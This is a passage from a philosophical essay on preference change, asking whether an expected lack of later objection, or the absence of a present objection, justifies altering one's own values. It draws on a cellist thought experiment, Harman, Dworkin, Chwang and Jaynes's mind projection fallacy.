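# Whether an agent can judge in advance that it will not disapprove of having its preferences changed

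## The question and the claims it runs together

Some choices change the person who makes them. Having a child, emigrating or joining a religious order may alter what someone cares about, and therefore the values by which they later judge the choice. Philosophers and decision theorists who study such choices have mostly asked which values ought to govern them. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* explains that deciding whether to take an umbrella is, in principle, a simple matter of weighing the chance of rain against how much one values staying dry and walking unencumbered. This method becomes a problem when one's values will differ before and after the choice. A person in that position may try to avoid the problem by arguing that nobody will object, either because the change seems fine now or because it will seem fine once it is done. Whether anyone can know this in advance,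 and what would follow from knowing it, are further questions.

Suppose a clinic offers a painless overnight procedure to a cellist who has played since she was six and earns her living in a string quartet. If she accepts, she will wake up caring about chess and no longer caring about music, and she will be glad she did it. Her memory, intelligence and health will not change. The clinic is honest and the procedure always works. Should the promise that she will be glad reassure her? And if she searches her mind this evening and finds no objection, has she learned something about the procedure, or only about her current state of mind?

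At least one medical case faintly resembles hers. Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014), in *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation*, describe a man of about sixty whose doctors had implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. For decades he had listened to the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch-language songs. About half a year after the operation he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio, and from then on he played almost nothing but Johnny Cash. Whenever the stimulators ran down, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites. He is a single patient, his taste did not change overnight, and nobody had set out to change it. He called himself a new and improved version of himself, but he meant his life after treatment in general, so the remark doesn't show that he approved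 of the change in his taste. Still, the case suggests that a brain intervention can alter a long-settled liking without giving the person any argument for the new one.

### Preferences and how they change

Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, finds that English speakers use "preference" to mean four things: enjoying one thing more than another, judging one thing better than another, favouring one group over another (as in "racial preferences"), and choosing one option over another. The cellist's problem concerns the second meaning in its most complete form, an all-things-considered ranking of one outcome over another. Such a ranking differs from a passing urge or a feeling of pleasure. After a bad rehearsal the cellist may want to throw her instrument in the river, and she probably enjoys a crossword more than an hour of scales, yet she still prefers a life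 with music to a life without it.

To be glad one did something is to prefer what happened to what would otherwise have happened, as Elizabeth Harman (2009) points out in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires*. The clinic is promising the cellist this preference rather than a mood, though "glad" sounds like the name of one. She could wake up cheerful and still wish that she had sent the clinic away. She could also lose her first six games of chess, feel wretched, and still be glad she had the procedure.

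Preferences can change because an agent's beliefs change or because its ranking of the possibilities changes. Lang and van der Torre, in *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, give an example of each. In the first, a diner wants the sushi on a plate, learns that it contains old fish, and stops wanting it. Both before and after the news, the diner ranks eating fresh sushi first, eating nothing second whatever the state of the fish, and eating old sushi last. Only the diner's belief about which possibility is real has changed. In the second, a person grows tired of a favourite brand of mustard and begins to like another. Here the ranking itself changes, though the person has learned nothing new about mustard.

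A basic preference change, like the one in the mustard example, is a change in what someone wants for its own sake that does not come from learning a new fact. If a doctor told the cellist that arthritis would soon end her playing, and she took up chess as the next best thing, her basic preferences would not have changed. With the procedure, by contrast, she learns nothing overnight that favours chess, so her later self will have no discovery to report that might have persuaded her the evening before.

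The order of events does not reliably show which kind of change has taken place. Suppose the quartet's violist dies and the cellist, on hearing of it, loses all interest in music. Her indifference comes after the news, but it does not follow from the news together with something else she wanted. The change is basic because the news caused it without giving her a reason for it.

Some economists have doubted that basic preferences ever change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes how George Stigler and Gary Becker tried in 1977 to explain addiction, habit and fashion by stable preferences combined with changes in prices, income and information. On their approach, one would say that the cellist had always wanted absorbing difficulty, and that music and chess are two ways of getting it. That might be true of some musicians, but this cellist wants the music itself,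 so describing her that way changes the example. The encyclopedia also lists evidence against their view, including that behaviour shifts with hormones, blood sugar and age, and that most people remember outgrowing the pleasures of childhood.

People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or about how they may be changed. A smoker, for example, may wish not to want cigarettes. The cellist might have both kinds. She might want to keep caring about music, and she might separately want any change in what she cares about to come through her own experience and not through a clinic. The second preference would give her an objection even to a procedure that made her love music more.

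### Four claims

When someone says of a proposed change "there will be nothing to disapprove of", the remark may express any of four claims. In the cellist's case they are these:

1. She will not disapprove of the change afterwards.
2. She does not disapprove of it now.
3. She has no reason to disapprove of it.
4. The change is not bad.

It is easy to slide down this list without noticing, and at each step the slide can go wrong.

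Suppose the offer appals her. She has spent years on the Bach suites, and she knows that the chess player she will be tomorrow will give them up. (Resisting a change of goals because one's changed successor would not pursue the old ones is called goal preservation.) Tomorrow she will be studying rook endings and feeling thankful for the change, so she disapproves now but will not disapprove afterwards. Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, reports a real case. A man hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring once they were parents, and he did not want to become boring too. He eventually had a child, became just as boring as he had feared, and was happy. He now approved of having preferences he had earlier not wanted to have. Ullmann-Margalit leaves open whether he chose rightly, and asks who would be answering that question and on whose behalf.

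Suppose instead that the offer leaves the cellist unmoved. The season has gone badly and chess sounds restful. But she has promised to coach her niece for an audition in the spring, and she cares a great deal whether the girl gets in. She has not realised that she will coach poorly if music means nothing to her. She does not disapprove of the procedure, though her existing concerns alone give her a reason to. Someone who does not disapprove may favour the change, be indifferent to it, or never have formed a view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that some gaps in a person's preferences can be filled in exactly one way, because a complete ranking is already there for reflection to uncover. If the cellist has a gap of that sort, her lack of disapproval shows only that she has not yet thought about the change. This is why some philosophers ask for reflective endorsement, meaning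 approval that survives informed and careful examination, rather than a mere absence of complaint.

The step from "the agent has no reason to disapprove" to "the change is not bad" is the most disputed of the three, because it depends on where reasons come from. Heathwood's *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare* sets out the main positions. On a desire-based view, only a person's desires, broadly understood, give that person reasons to act. On a value-based view, reasons come only from facts about what is good or bad. Hybrid views allow both sources. If the desire-based view also covers reasons for disapproving, a colder cellist could have no reason to disapprove of the change. She would have no niece, she would not care whether the other three players lose their livelihood when she leaves, and the change would frustrate none of her other desires. The change may still be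 bad, however, because it ruins three careers.

A defender of the value-based view will reply that the ruin of three careers is itself a reason to disapprove, whether or not she cares. On that view the example fails, and if "she has a reason" means only that a reason exists, the last two claims are either both true or both false. If it means that the reason is available to her, one claim can still be true while the other is false. Suppose the procedure has a defect that nobody could have detected and that will shorten her life by twenty years. Nothing available to her this evening counts against accepting, yet accepting would be a disaster. So there is a gap between the last two claims on any theory of reasons, but its size depends on the theory, and anyone whose argument relies on closing it needs to say which theory they are assuming.

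### Two inferences

Two arguments start from something the cellist can know this evening and conclude that she may accept the change. In the first, she looks for a present objection, meaning a reason against the change that she can state before it happens. She finds none, concludes that there is nothing to object to, and accepts. This argument starts from her not disapproving now, so it has to justify both of the remaining steps on the list.

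The other argument starts from later approval, which is the changed person's preference that the change was made rather than not. The cellist predicts that she will approve later and infers that she ought to go ahead. Harman gives the pattern as "If I work on my paper, I'll be glad I did it" and "Therefore, I should work on my paper", and remarks that people reason in this way all the time, often sensibly. The argument moves directly from the top of the list to a verdict at the bottom. The cellist can make this argument even if she objects to the change now, since she may tell herself that the objection will be gone by morning.

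The two arguments can lead to opposite advice. If the offer horrifies her, the argument from later approval still permits her to accept, but the argument from present objections does not. If the offer doesn't trouble her but the clinic admits that most of its patients later wish they had refused, only the argument from present objections permits her to accept.

### Why later approval can come so cheaply

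In the cellist's case, the claim about her attitude afterwards is the easiest of the four to establish, although it looks like the hardest because it concerns the future. Comparing two versions of the procedure shows why.

The narrow version replaces her love of music with a love of chess and leaves her meta-preferences alone. She wakes up wanting to play chess but still believing that people should not get their passions from clinics, so she may well disapprove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Elijah Millgram that shows how this could happen. To do his job better, a car salesman makes himself like the useless extras that his company fits to its cars. Then the company lays him off, and the dealer offers him a car with all of them. He remembers how he came to like the extras and does not act on the liking. The change in his preferences left intact his standards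 for which preferences to take seriously.

The broad version also changes the cellist's standards. It removes her belief that passions ought not to come from clinics, along with anything else that might lead her to regret the exchange. The clinic now installs her approval along with her interest in chess, and can guarantee one as firmly as the other. It could guarantee her approval just as firmly if it replaced music with counting gravel or tormenting her neighbours. Later approval that exists only because the change produced it can therefore follow good and bad changes alike.

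A little probability makes the point exact. Let G stand for "the change is good" and A for "she approves afterwards", and suppose that she has the procedure. By Bayes' rule,

P(G | A) = P(A | G) × P(G) / P(A).

With the broad version, the chess player will approve whether the change is good or bad, so P(A | G) and P(A) both equal 1, and P(G | A) equals P(G). Knowing that she will approve therefore gives her no evidence about whether the change is good or bad. But the calculation treats her approval only as evidence, so it does not count against the view that her contentment is itself one of the things that would make the change good.

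Choices outside the clinic usually fall between the two versions. Oxford University Press (2021), introducing Ullmann-Margalit's work, explains a person's "rationality base" as the beliefs, desires and other resources they draw on in making any decision. The biggest decisions change that base irreversibly. The reluctant father, for example, acquired a parent's preferences and, it seems, a parent's opinion of them. But nobody designed his approval, and he could have failed to develop it. He might therefore learn something from his approval, which the cellist could not do after the broad procedure.

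### Changing oneself and changing someone else

All four claims are about the change and the cellist's attitude to it, not about who may make it. Suppose they are all true, and her husband, tired of the practising, arranges for the clinic to treat her in her sleep. He may be right that life as a chess player will be no worse for her and that she will thank him, but he has still made a decision that was hers to make. Conversely, she may be entitled to choose a change for herself that is in fact a mistake.

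People often want others to have different preferences. *Preference over preferences* mentions parents who wish that their child preferred homework to television, and people who wish that a partner preferred to marry. Most of them go no further than persuasion, which leaves the other person free to disagree. It is harder when someone has to decide for a person who cannot. Harman discusses parents who are choosing whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant and foresee that, if they decline, both they and the grown child will probably be glad that they declined. The parents have to choose one way or the other, and the baby has no view to consult. Any authority they have comes from being the child's parents, and a stranger would not gain the same authority by correctly predicting that the child would be glad.

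## The case for accepting a change one will not object to

An adult considering a change to their own preferences is in a simpler position than the parents of a deaf baby, because the decision is clearly the adult's to make. In a 2015 online discussion, someone asked why they should want to resist changes to their preferences at all. They understood that a change would make their present preferences less likely to be satisfied, but they expected to be happier with the new ones once they had them and couldn't see what they would have to complain about. The discussion includes both arguments for permitting such a change, one from having no present objection and the other from later approval. Philosophers writing about parents and consent have developed the second in more detail.

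### Carrots, peppers and friends

One respondent considered a person who likes carrots, dislikes bell peppers, and could painlessly reverse the two tastes. The respondent saw no reason to want or avoid the swap, and thought it sensible to have no view.

The case works because narrow preferences usually serve wider ones. The respondent's liking for carrots served a wish to eat, which in turn served a wish to have basic needs met, and one can judge a change in the narrow preference by its effect on the wider ones. Losing a taste for cheeseburgers would help the respondent stay healthy, which was a reason to lose it. The respondent doubted that there was any reason to lose the taste for carrots and get nothing in return. Swapping it for a taste for peppers would leave the respondent just as well off, because peppers would then give as much pleasure as carrots do now.

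Someone who still refuses seems to favour carrots merely because they happen to like them. Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a check on this kind of attachment to the status quo in *The Reversal Test*. Their opening example is a safe and affordable way of raising human intelligence. According to the EA Forum's *The reversal test*, someone who thinks it would be bad both to increase and to decrease a quantity has to explain why. Very few of the quantity's possible values can be local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present value were one of them, according to a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Reversal test*. Bostrom and Ord add that people can often give such an explanation, and that preferring the status quo is sometimes justified.

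Tastes in vegetables do not lie along a scale, so the test needs adapting, which one can do by swapping the starting points. Suppose a person who likes peppers could come to like carrots. If the carrot lover thinks this person should also refuse the change, then the carrot lover believes that people should keep whatever taste they have, and it is hard to think of anything about vegetables that would support that belief.

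Does it follow that one should accept the swap? Ullmann-Margalit describes a guest who is offered a bowl of seemingly identical candies, may take only one, and would rather have one than none. The guest has no reason to take one candy over another, so if choosing means choosing for a reason, the guest cannot choose. Leibniz, whom she quotes, held that there can be no choice between things that are absolutely indifferent. Guests still take a candy, which Ullmann-Margalit calls "picking", and nobody thinks they have acted wrongly.

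If the carrot lover is in the guest's position, they may accept the swap or refuse it. Someone who refuses makes a mistake only if they think they were obliged to keep their taste for carrots. The argument supports a stronger conclusion if someone offers the carrot lover ten dollars to go through with the swap. They then have a reason to accept and still have none to refuse, so refusing would be a mistake. Anyone who is indifferent between their present preferences and some others should be willing to switch for a very small payment.

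The respondent then changed the example from vegetables to people. Suppose you like Alex and dislike Chris, and you can painlessly reverse this. The respondent hoped you would have reasons for liking Alex. If you had no good reasons, and the change would cause no great social awkwardness, then perhaps Alex and Chris were interchangeable, and you might do well to choose your friends more deliberately.

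This is harder to accept than the verdict on carrots. Someone who is fond of Alex normally wants to stay fond of Alex and would not trade Alex for an equally good substitute. Such a person already objects to the swap, even if they can't name any quality that Alex has and Chris lacks. If they had begun by liking Chris, they would have refused to swap Chris for Alex, but this does not undermine their objection, because we would expect both refusals from a friend. So the argument from no present objection applies only to someone who finds no merit in Alex that Chris lacks and has no wish to stay attached to Alex in particular.

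The respondent proposed repeating this until you reach a preference you do mind changing. You might give up a preference for tall friends over short ones, but not a preference for friends who help orphans over friends who kick them. You could then ask what the second preference rests on, which might be a moral conviction, a matter of taste or a social norm. The procedure is sensible, and it shows how modest the argument is, because it leaves alone every preference that the person minds losing. The cellist could use it to give up her taste in rosin, but to give up music she would first have to search her wider preferences and find that chess would serve them all just as well.

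### Who has to live in the future

The questioner had a more drastic case in mind. Suppose someone tells you, "Tonight we will modify you to want to kill puppies." This would be bad by the questioner's current preferences, but they would no longer think so after the modification, so they felt unable to say anything against it.

Here the questioner does have a present objection, and they have to explain why it should not count. They argued that the future self has a better claim than the present self to care about what the future world is like, because the future self will live in that world and feel its effects. They regarded their future self as morally equivalent to their present self, other things being equal, and therefore deferred to its preferences about how the future world should be arranged. They added that for the same reason they did not now defer to the preferences of their past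 self.

The comparison with the past is the most persuasive part of this case. Suppose that at nine the cellist wanted more than anything to keep horses when she grew up. At forty she lives in a flat near the concert hall and no longer wants them. Nobody thinks she is wronging the child. If asked why the child's wishes no longer bind her, she might well say that she is the one who has to live her life now. But the woman who wakes up tomorrow caring about chess could give the same reason for not following the cellist's wishes. Unless the cellist's present self has some special authority that her past and future selves lack, it seems that each self should govern its own time.

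Despite this view, the questioner still acted on their present preferences by trying to work towards a better world, and explained that these were their best prediction of their future preferences. For most people on most days this is a good prediction, so it makes no practical difference whether they follow their present preferences or defer to their later ones. It does make a difference when a person knows that their preferences are going to change, because their present preferences are then a bad prediction. If those preferences had authority only as a prediction, they lose it in this case.

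The later self also has knowledge that the earlier self lacks. John Stuart Mill generally thought that people are the best judges of their own interests, but he made an exception for someone who tries to decide irrevocably now what will be best for them at some distant time. *Paternalism*, by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, quotes the passage. Mill thought that a person's judgment deserves trust when it rests on actual experience, especially present experience. The cellist has never cared deeply about chess, but her later self will know at first hand what that is like.

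Mill's exception does not clearly favour accepting the procedure, though. If the procedure is irreversible, accepting it is an irrevocable decision that the cellist makes before she has the relevant experience, whereas if she refuses, she can still accept later. Someone who took Mill's warning seriously might want a trial period first, and would be wary of a clinic that did not offer one.

A different difficulty is that the puppies will also live in the future world and be affected by it, which was the questioner's reason for deferring to the future self. If being affected gives someone a claim, the puppies have a rather strong one, and the modified person's enthusiasm does not cancel it. The argument is therefore strongest when a change mainly affects the person who undergoes it. In such cases it remains a serious argument, because most people think an adult may disregard what they wanted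 as a child, and it is not obvious what else would explain this.

### A parent's wager

Parents rely on later approval all the time, and they have a better excuse than the questioner did, since a small child has few settled views to override. Dworkin defines paternalism roughly as interfering with a person's liberty for reasons that concern only that person's own good. Children lack some of the capacities that fully rational decisions require. For example, they find it very hard to delay gratification for long. Because they face real dangers, some with permanent effects, he thinks parents may restrict a child's freedom and even have a duty to do so.

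Dworkin then describes a moral limit on this power. The parent is wagering that the child will eventually recognise the wisdom of the restrictions. Dworkin calls this "future-oriented consent", which depends on what the child will come to welcome rather than what the child welcomes now. Parents who take a screaming five-year-old to the dentist, for example, are betting that he will be thankful for his teeth at thirty.

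This idea is narrower than the questioner's in two ways. First, the child must come to *see the correctness* of what the parents did, which is possible only if it was correct. Second, Dworkin introduces future-oriented consent as a limit on a power that parents already have for other reasons, so a restriction is acceptable only if the child will come to recognise its wisdom. The questioner needs the converse, that a change is acceptable if the changed person will approve of it, and this doesn't follow from Dworkin's limit.

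For adults, Dworkin sometimes gives the earlier self authority over the later one. Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him, because he knows what the Sirens' song will do to him. Dworkin thinks the crew may ignore his pleas even if he claims to have changed his mind, since a change of mind was what he wanted to guard against. Dworkin also considers a driver who knows the statistics but still finds fastening a seat belt too inconvenient. After a serious accident, this driver would admit that the inconvenience had not been so bad. Dworkin treats that prediction as relevant, but observes that people are more reluctant to accept interference when the disagreement is about values than when it is about facts.

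In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) turns the parent's wager into an explicit principle. Unlike Dworkin's remark about a limit, the principle states a sufficient condition. In its simplest version, it is morally permissible for me to treat you in some way if I can predict that you will be glad I did. Howard rejects this version, since you might be glad only because you were misinformed or irrational. A better version requires that you will be glad reasonably and with adequate knowledge of your situation. Howard also requires that you endorse the decision rather than just accept its result. If a father gambles his child's modest college fund on the slot machines and quadruples it, the child may be pleased with the money and still think the decision was indefensible.

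Howard gives several reasons for taking the amended principle seriously. It fits what parents already do when they sign a child up for piano lessons or serve unfamiliar food. Parents who follow it consider the child's own attitudes, even future ones, so they don't have to settle what is objectively best when reasonable people disagree, as they do about homeschooling. The principle also covers only whether a decision is permissible, which suits parents who have careers, friends and civic duties and cannot always do what is best for their child.

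The reason most relevant to the cellist concerns experiences that change what a person values. A child who has never enjoyed papaya salad can't yet appreciate the case for learning to like it, but can have reason to trust a parent who went through the same change. Parents who have not been through it can ask people who have, and may then be able to predict that their child will endorse a decision, even if they don't fully understand why. Similarly, the cellist cannot imagine caring about chess more than music, but if the clinic has treated other musicians, she can talk to them. Howard does not think predicted endorsement is enough by itself, and neither Elizabeth Harman nor John Rawls would accept that it is, because the decision may produce the attitude that is supposed to justify it.

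### Consent after the fact

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, goes further than Dworkin. Everyone agrees that prior consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible, as when a patient agrees to surgery. Chwang argues that if this is so, consent given afterwards can do the same. He has in mind practical cases such as emergency medical research, where the patient cannot consent in advance. He answers each objection to subsequent consent by arguing that the same problem arises for prior consent, which nobody rejects for that reason.

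Much depends on Chwang's definition of consent as not minding, in the sense of giving up any right to demand compensation or press charges. Consent differs from gratitude, because a person can consent to something they do not want. Chwang had no desire for a graduate student to cite a draft of his paper, but when the student had already done so and asked for permission, he didn't mind and said so. A person can also be grateful for something without consenting to it. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and it turns out that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled inside. You can be glad that it happened and still bill the prankster for your ruined belongings.

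Consent in Chwang's sense can occur without later approval, and later approval can occur without consent. The chess player may prefer that the change took place, which is later approval, and still hold the clinic liable for something it did to her. Or she may wish she had stayed a musician and yet bear the clinic no grudge. Someone who promises that she will be glad has therefore not promised that she will consent, and any defense of later approval that borrows Chwang's argument has to account for this difference.

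Chwang answers the objection that people remember the past badly. Peter Gardner, a philosopher of education, had described adults who idealize their schooldays and others who dismiss the sufferings of the young, including their own, as unimportant. Either habit makes it easier to approve of what one's parents did. Chwang replies that both distortions also affect how people view the future. People idealize the future when they agree to something without considering its drawbacks, and they can discount future pain just as they discount past pain. Perhaps an agent's attitude should count for more at times when the agent is better informed, but that is an objection to uninformed consent whenever it is given.

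The reply succeeds against anyone who would rule out later attitudes in principle. The cellist who distrusts her future contentment because memory makes the past look better than it was should be equally suspicious of her present horror, which may come from picturing the loss of music vividly and the pleasures of chess hardly at all. The reply cannot settle how often each distortion occurs. Chwang sees no reason to think that distortion is worse looking back, and says that even if it were, we should set aside the distorted cases.

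He treats the uncertainty of the future in the same way. Someone we expect to consent later may be struck by lightning first. If consent must really occur, then relying on prior consent is risky too, since someone could trick a surgeon into believing that a patient had agreed. If a reasonable expectation of consent is enough, the surgeon is excused, but so is a person who pulls a stranger back from an unsafe bridge, expecting the stranger not to mind, and never finds out because lightning strikes the stranger first. He argues that critics are wrong to apply the strict standard to later consent and the lenient one to earlier consent.

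People also change their minds more than once, and Chwang does not conclude that the latest opinion wins. Someone who refused yesterday while sober and agreed a moment ago while drunk has not clearly agreed. Chwang thinks a conscientious person has to consider both whether the subject minded beforehand and whether they will mind afterwards, and he admits he has no general rule for weighing the answers. This is much less than the questioner wanted, because the questioner's objection before the modification still counts.

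Chwang's discussion of brainwashing weakens the case further. He says that a mad scientist who brainwashes people into consenting afterwards is cheating, and that their earlier opinion must count for more than their later one. Children indoctrinated by a cult may have had no earlier opinion, so for them he relies on how the consent came about. Consent has no force if its cause bypassed the person's rational faculties. This is equally true of prior consent, so it is no reason to treat later consent as weaker. But nobody argued with the person who now wants to kill puppies or showed them anything, so on Chwang's own account their approval should not count.

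The cellist's case is less clear, because she would walk into the clinic of her own accord. If she agrees while thinking clearly, that consent already entitles the clinic to treat her, and her consent afterwards adds nothing. If she refuses, her refusal may outweigh her later consent. Chwang concedes that a refusal at the time can outweigh consent at another time when something as intimate as sex is at stake, and it would be odd to give a person's deepest attachments less protection.

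### Pills

Respondents in the 2015 discussion tried to refute the questioner with examples. One asked whether you would take a pill that would make you look forward to suicide and then kill yourself at once, feeling extremely happy. If later approval is enough, it seems that you should, because nobody who takes the pill ever regrets it.

The questioner said no, and denied that this was inconsistent. They had a meta-preference about the total happiness of their future self, and the pill would cut that happiness off. They added that since there was some chance of living forever, the pill would have to supply infinite happiness to make up for it. The arithmetic behind this is simple. If a person has a probability *p* of living forever, with at least a fixed amount of happiness *h* in each year, then that possibility contributes

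*p* × (*h* + *h* + *h* + …)

to their expected happiness. The sum is infinite however small *p* is, so no finite burst of joy could match it. The calculation leaves out the chance of living forever in misery, and the questioner hardly needed it. Forty more ordinary years would outweigh a few blissful minutes unless the bliss was beyond anything people have known.

The questioner also had an easier answer. They deferred to the future self because that self would live in the future world. The pill leaves nobody to live in that world, so no later self has a better claim, apart from one who exists for a few moments and wants to stop existing.

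That answer does not work for another respondent's example, the "murder pill", which would make you willing to kill. A person who takes one survives and may be perfectly content. In Greg Egan's short story "Axiomatic", a widower buys something similar, a brain implant that will suspend his belief in the value of human life so that he can shoot the man who killed his wife. The respondent said that the questioner's reasoning leads to a readiness to take murder pills, as well as to indifference about dying and about killing (since the dead have no preferences left to frustrate). The respondent thought this conclusion so plainly false that some premise had to be false too, even if no one could say which, and concluded that people can and must have preferences about their preferences.

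The questioner agreed that they had such preferences and would not choose to become a killer of puppies. They were troubled by an intervention that, like the broad version of the cellist's procedure, changed the meta-preference too. Their later self would then have no complaint at either level, and they did not know how to justify refusing. If they appealed to a still higher preference, a stronger pill could change that one too. Whether a refusal needs support from ever higher preferences depends on what authority present values have.

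Neither side has quite answered the other. The respondent is entitled to be more certain that murder pills are bad than that the questioner's premises are true, just as someone can know that a proof that 1 = 2 contains an error before finding the division by zero. But the questioner asked what the error was, and rejecting the conclusion does not locate it. The questioner's reply shows that the respondent cannot base a refusal on their later self's reaction, because a thorough enough pill controls that reaction completely. The respondent's current meta-preference may still be a reason to refuse now. To rule that out, the questioner needs the premise that a preference stops counting today if it will be gone tomorrow, and the murder pill is the best reason to doubt that premise.

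### What each argument needs

The argument from no present objection succeeds only if the agent has considered what is relevant, which the cellist failed to do when she forgot about her niece, and has no objection because they are indifferent rather than uncertain. Even then, the agent may either accept or refuse the change until some other reason favors one choice. A preference between carrots and peppers meets these conditions easily because so little depends on it.

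Defenders of the argument from later approval need more than an accurate forecast, since the clinic can guarantee one. They have to explain why approval produced by the change should count at all, and why it should outweigh an objection the agent holds now, with a clear head and for reasons it can state. They also have to say what happens to everyone else who will live in the future world. The parents in Dworkin's example can answer part of this, since they are betting that the child will recognise something that was true all along. Chwang can answer part of it by excluding consent that bypassed a person's reason. The questioner can use neither answer, having wanted the later self's approval to count however it came about.

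## Why not seeing an objection does not show that there is none

The argument from no present objection begins with a search for objections. On the evening before her appointment, the cellist asks herself what would be wrong with giving up music for chess, and nothing comes to mind. "I don't know that there's anything bad about it," she tells her husband. Her remark is honest and very likely true, but it is only about what she knows. She needs to find out whether the procedure will harm her or anyone else.

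### Her knowledge and the procedure

The case against relying on her remark takes four steps.

1. "I do not know whether this change is bad" is true or false because of what the speaker knows.
2. Whether the change is bad depends on something else, such as what it will do to her and to the people around her.
3. Her knowledge could therefore change while the procedure, and everything that makes it good or bad, stayed the same.
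4. So her not knowing cannot by itself make the change harmless.

The procedure can be harmful without the cellist knowing it, as her niece's audition shows. Suppose the cellist has forgotten her promise to coach the girl, but the quartet's second violinist remembers it. If the cellist's ignorance made the procedure harmless, it would oddly become harmful only when the violinist rang to remind her. The girl's chances would be the same even if one called the procedure harmless "for the cellist" and harmful "for the violinist" until that call.

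The argument doesn't show that the change is bad, or even probably bad, because "I do not know whether it is harmless" describes only the speaker too. It also leaves open that a search which finds no objection may be good evidence that there is none. Anyone who thinks that a bad change is simply one the speaker now disapproves of will reject the claim that badness depends on "something else".

### The mind projection fallacy

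The physicist E. T. Jaynes named the general mistake the "mind projection fallacy". In *Clearing Up Mysteries*, Jaynes (1989) describes it as confusing statements about our knowledge of the world with statements about the world itself. One of his examples is an explanation of the uncertainty principle in quantum physics that students used to hear, which draws a conclusion about a particle from the physicist's ignorance of it: the particle's momentum is unknown, and therefore it has a high kinetic energy.

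A year later, Jaynes's *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990) divided the fallacy into two forms. People may take something they have imagined for a real property of nature, or they may take their own ignorance of a matter as a sign that it is unsettled in nature itself. The cellist's mistake resembles the second, but she goes further by concluding that the procedure is harmless, not merely that it is unsettled whether it is harmful. That is a definite conclusion and needs evidence of its own.

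Jaynes was attacking the doctrine that some quantum events have no cause. He argued that no experiment could show this, because the most anyone could conclude is that they had found no cause, and we could then ask how hard they had looked. He complained that his opponents had not looked at all, because their theory implied that there was nothing to find. Many physicists think he was wrong about quantum theory, and they have grounds for this other than a failure to find causes. It is still worth asking the cellist how hard she looked for an objection. If she replies that she didn't look very hard, because a change of taste can't be bad, she has assumed what she set out to establish.

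In *Probability is in the Mind*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, imagines a coin that you know to be biased, though you don't know which way. Before you see how it has landed, you should put the probability of heads at one half. That figure measures your information rather than a property of the coin, since a biased coin by definition favours one side. A robot with good eyesight and a knowledge of physics might watch a coin about to be tossed and predict the result with 90 per cent accuracy. Its figure would differ from yours, but neither of you would be wrong about the coin. Yudkowsky concludes that "a blank map does not correspond to a blank territory". In *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, he argues that the vitalists likewise mistook their ignorance for a fact about the world when they posited a mysterious substance to account for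 living things they could not explain.

Yudkowsky discusses a case even closer to the cellist's in an aside in his essay *The Meaning of Right*. Some people, on learning that events carry no physical label marking them as right or wrong, decide that nothing has any value. He thinks they are treating a missing label as if it were a label that read "zero". The cellist likewise has no estimate of the harm the procedure would do, and she treats that harm as zero.

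Jaynes was writing about physics and statistics, and the examples in Yudkowsky's essay on probability are coins, children and playing cards, but the online post *Self-modification, morality, and drugs* discusses people who alter themselves. It compares moral impulses with an immune system. Whether a particle is harmless pollen or a dangerous pathogen is a matter of fact, and that fact explains why one would want the immune system to ignore the particle or attack it. The post suggests that the same may be true of moral impulses, and that when a consistent person decides that something matters morally, they are deciding that they would not alter themselves to stop noticing it. A person with hay fever who wanted to switch off a reaction would therefore first find out what was causing it, because not knowing what the particle is does not show that it is pollen.

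### Indifferent, unsure, or unable to rank

"I can't see anything against it" can express different states of mind. If the cellist is indifferent, she has compared the two lives and judged that neither is better. If she is uncertain, she has reached no judgment, though one life may be much better than the other. Or perhaps nobody could rank the two lives, however much they knew. Philosophers usually call options incomparable if no ranking of any kind holds between them. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that in many such cases the options can be compared after all, but are "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

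A small payment can help to tell these states apart. Ten dollars was enough to make the carrot lover swap vegetables, because any bonus breaks an exact tie. If the clinic offers the cellist ten dollars and she still cannot decide, she had not judged the two lives to be equal. She may be uncertain, or the lives may be on a par, and ten dollars would not settle the matter in either case. To tell which it is, she has to ask whether there is anything left to learn. An uncertain cellist might make up her mind after talking to former patients or remembering her niece. If the lives are on a par, she could know everything about both and still be unable to rank one above the other.

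An agent can conclude that either of two options will do if it is indifferent between them, but not if it merely doesn't know which is better. Ullmann-Margalit's guest can take any of the candies because they are identical, but someone who cannot tell a field mushroom from a poisonous death cap does not choose between them arbitrarily.

Parity is harder, because the cellist may well be entitled to choose either of two lives that are on a par. But she can't treat them as interchangeable. Suppose a life in chess is on a par both with her life in music and with a slightly worse life in music, identical except for an inferior cello. If she treated the lives as interchangeable in both cases, she could swap music for chess and then chess for the worse life in music. She would end with a life she ranks below the one she started with, even though she considered neither swap a step down. This can't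 happen with exactly equal options. If music and chess were equal, music with an inferior cello would be worse than chess, and she would refuse the second swap.

Indifference should be rare when a change is large. In their work on moral conflict, Sahlin et al. distinguish uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about values, and treat certainty about both as a special case. The cellist may be unsure whether she would still coach well and how much her niece's hopes matter compared with her own exhaustion. She has to settle both questions before she can call herself indifferent.

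She may also have conflicting values rather than be unsure what she values. *Value uncertainty*, an essay that classifies the ways people can be unsure of what they value, describes Dana, who wants to maximise welfare and also wants to respect people's rights absolutely. Dana might waste a lot of time trying to work out which of these values she really has, when she has both. Similarly, a cellist who longs both to rest and to keep playing might say "I don't know what I think" when she does have an objection to the procedure but also has a desire that conflicts with it.

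### When finding nothing counts as evidence

If you glance around a rehearsal room and don't see a grand piano, you have good evidence that there isn't one, because a piano would be hard to miss. But you can learn almost nothing about woodworm from the same glance.

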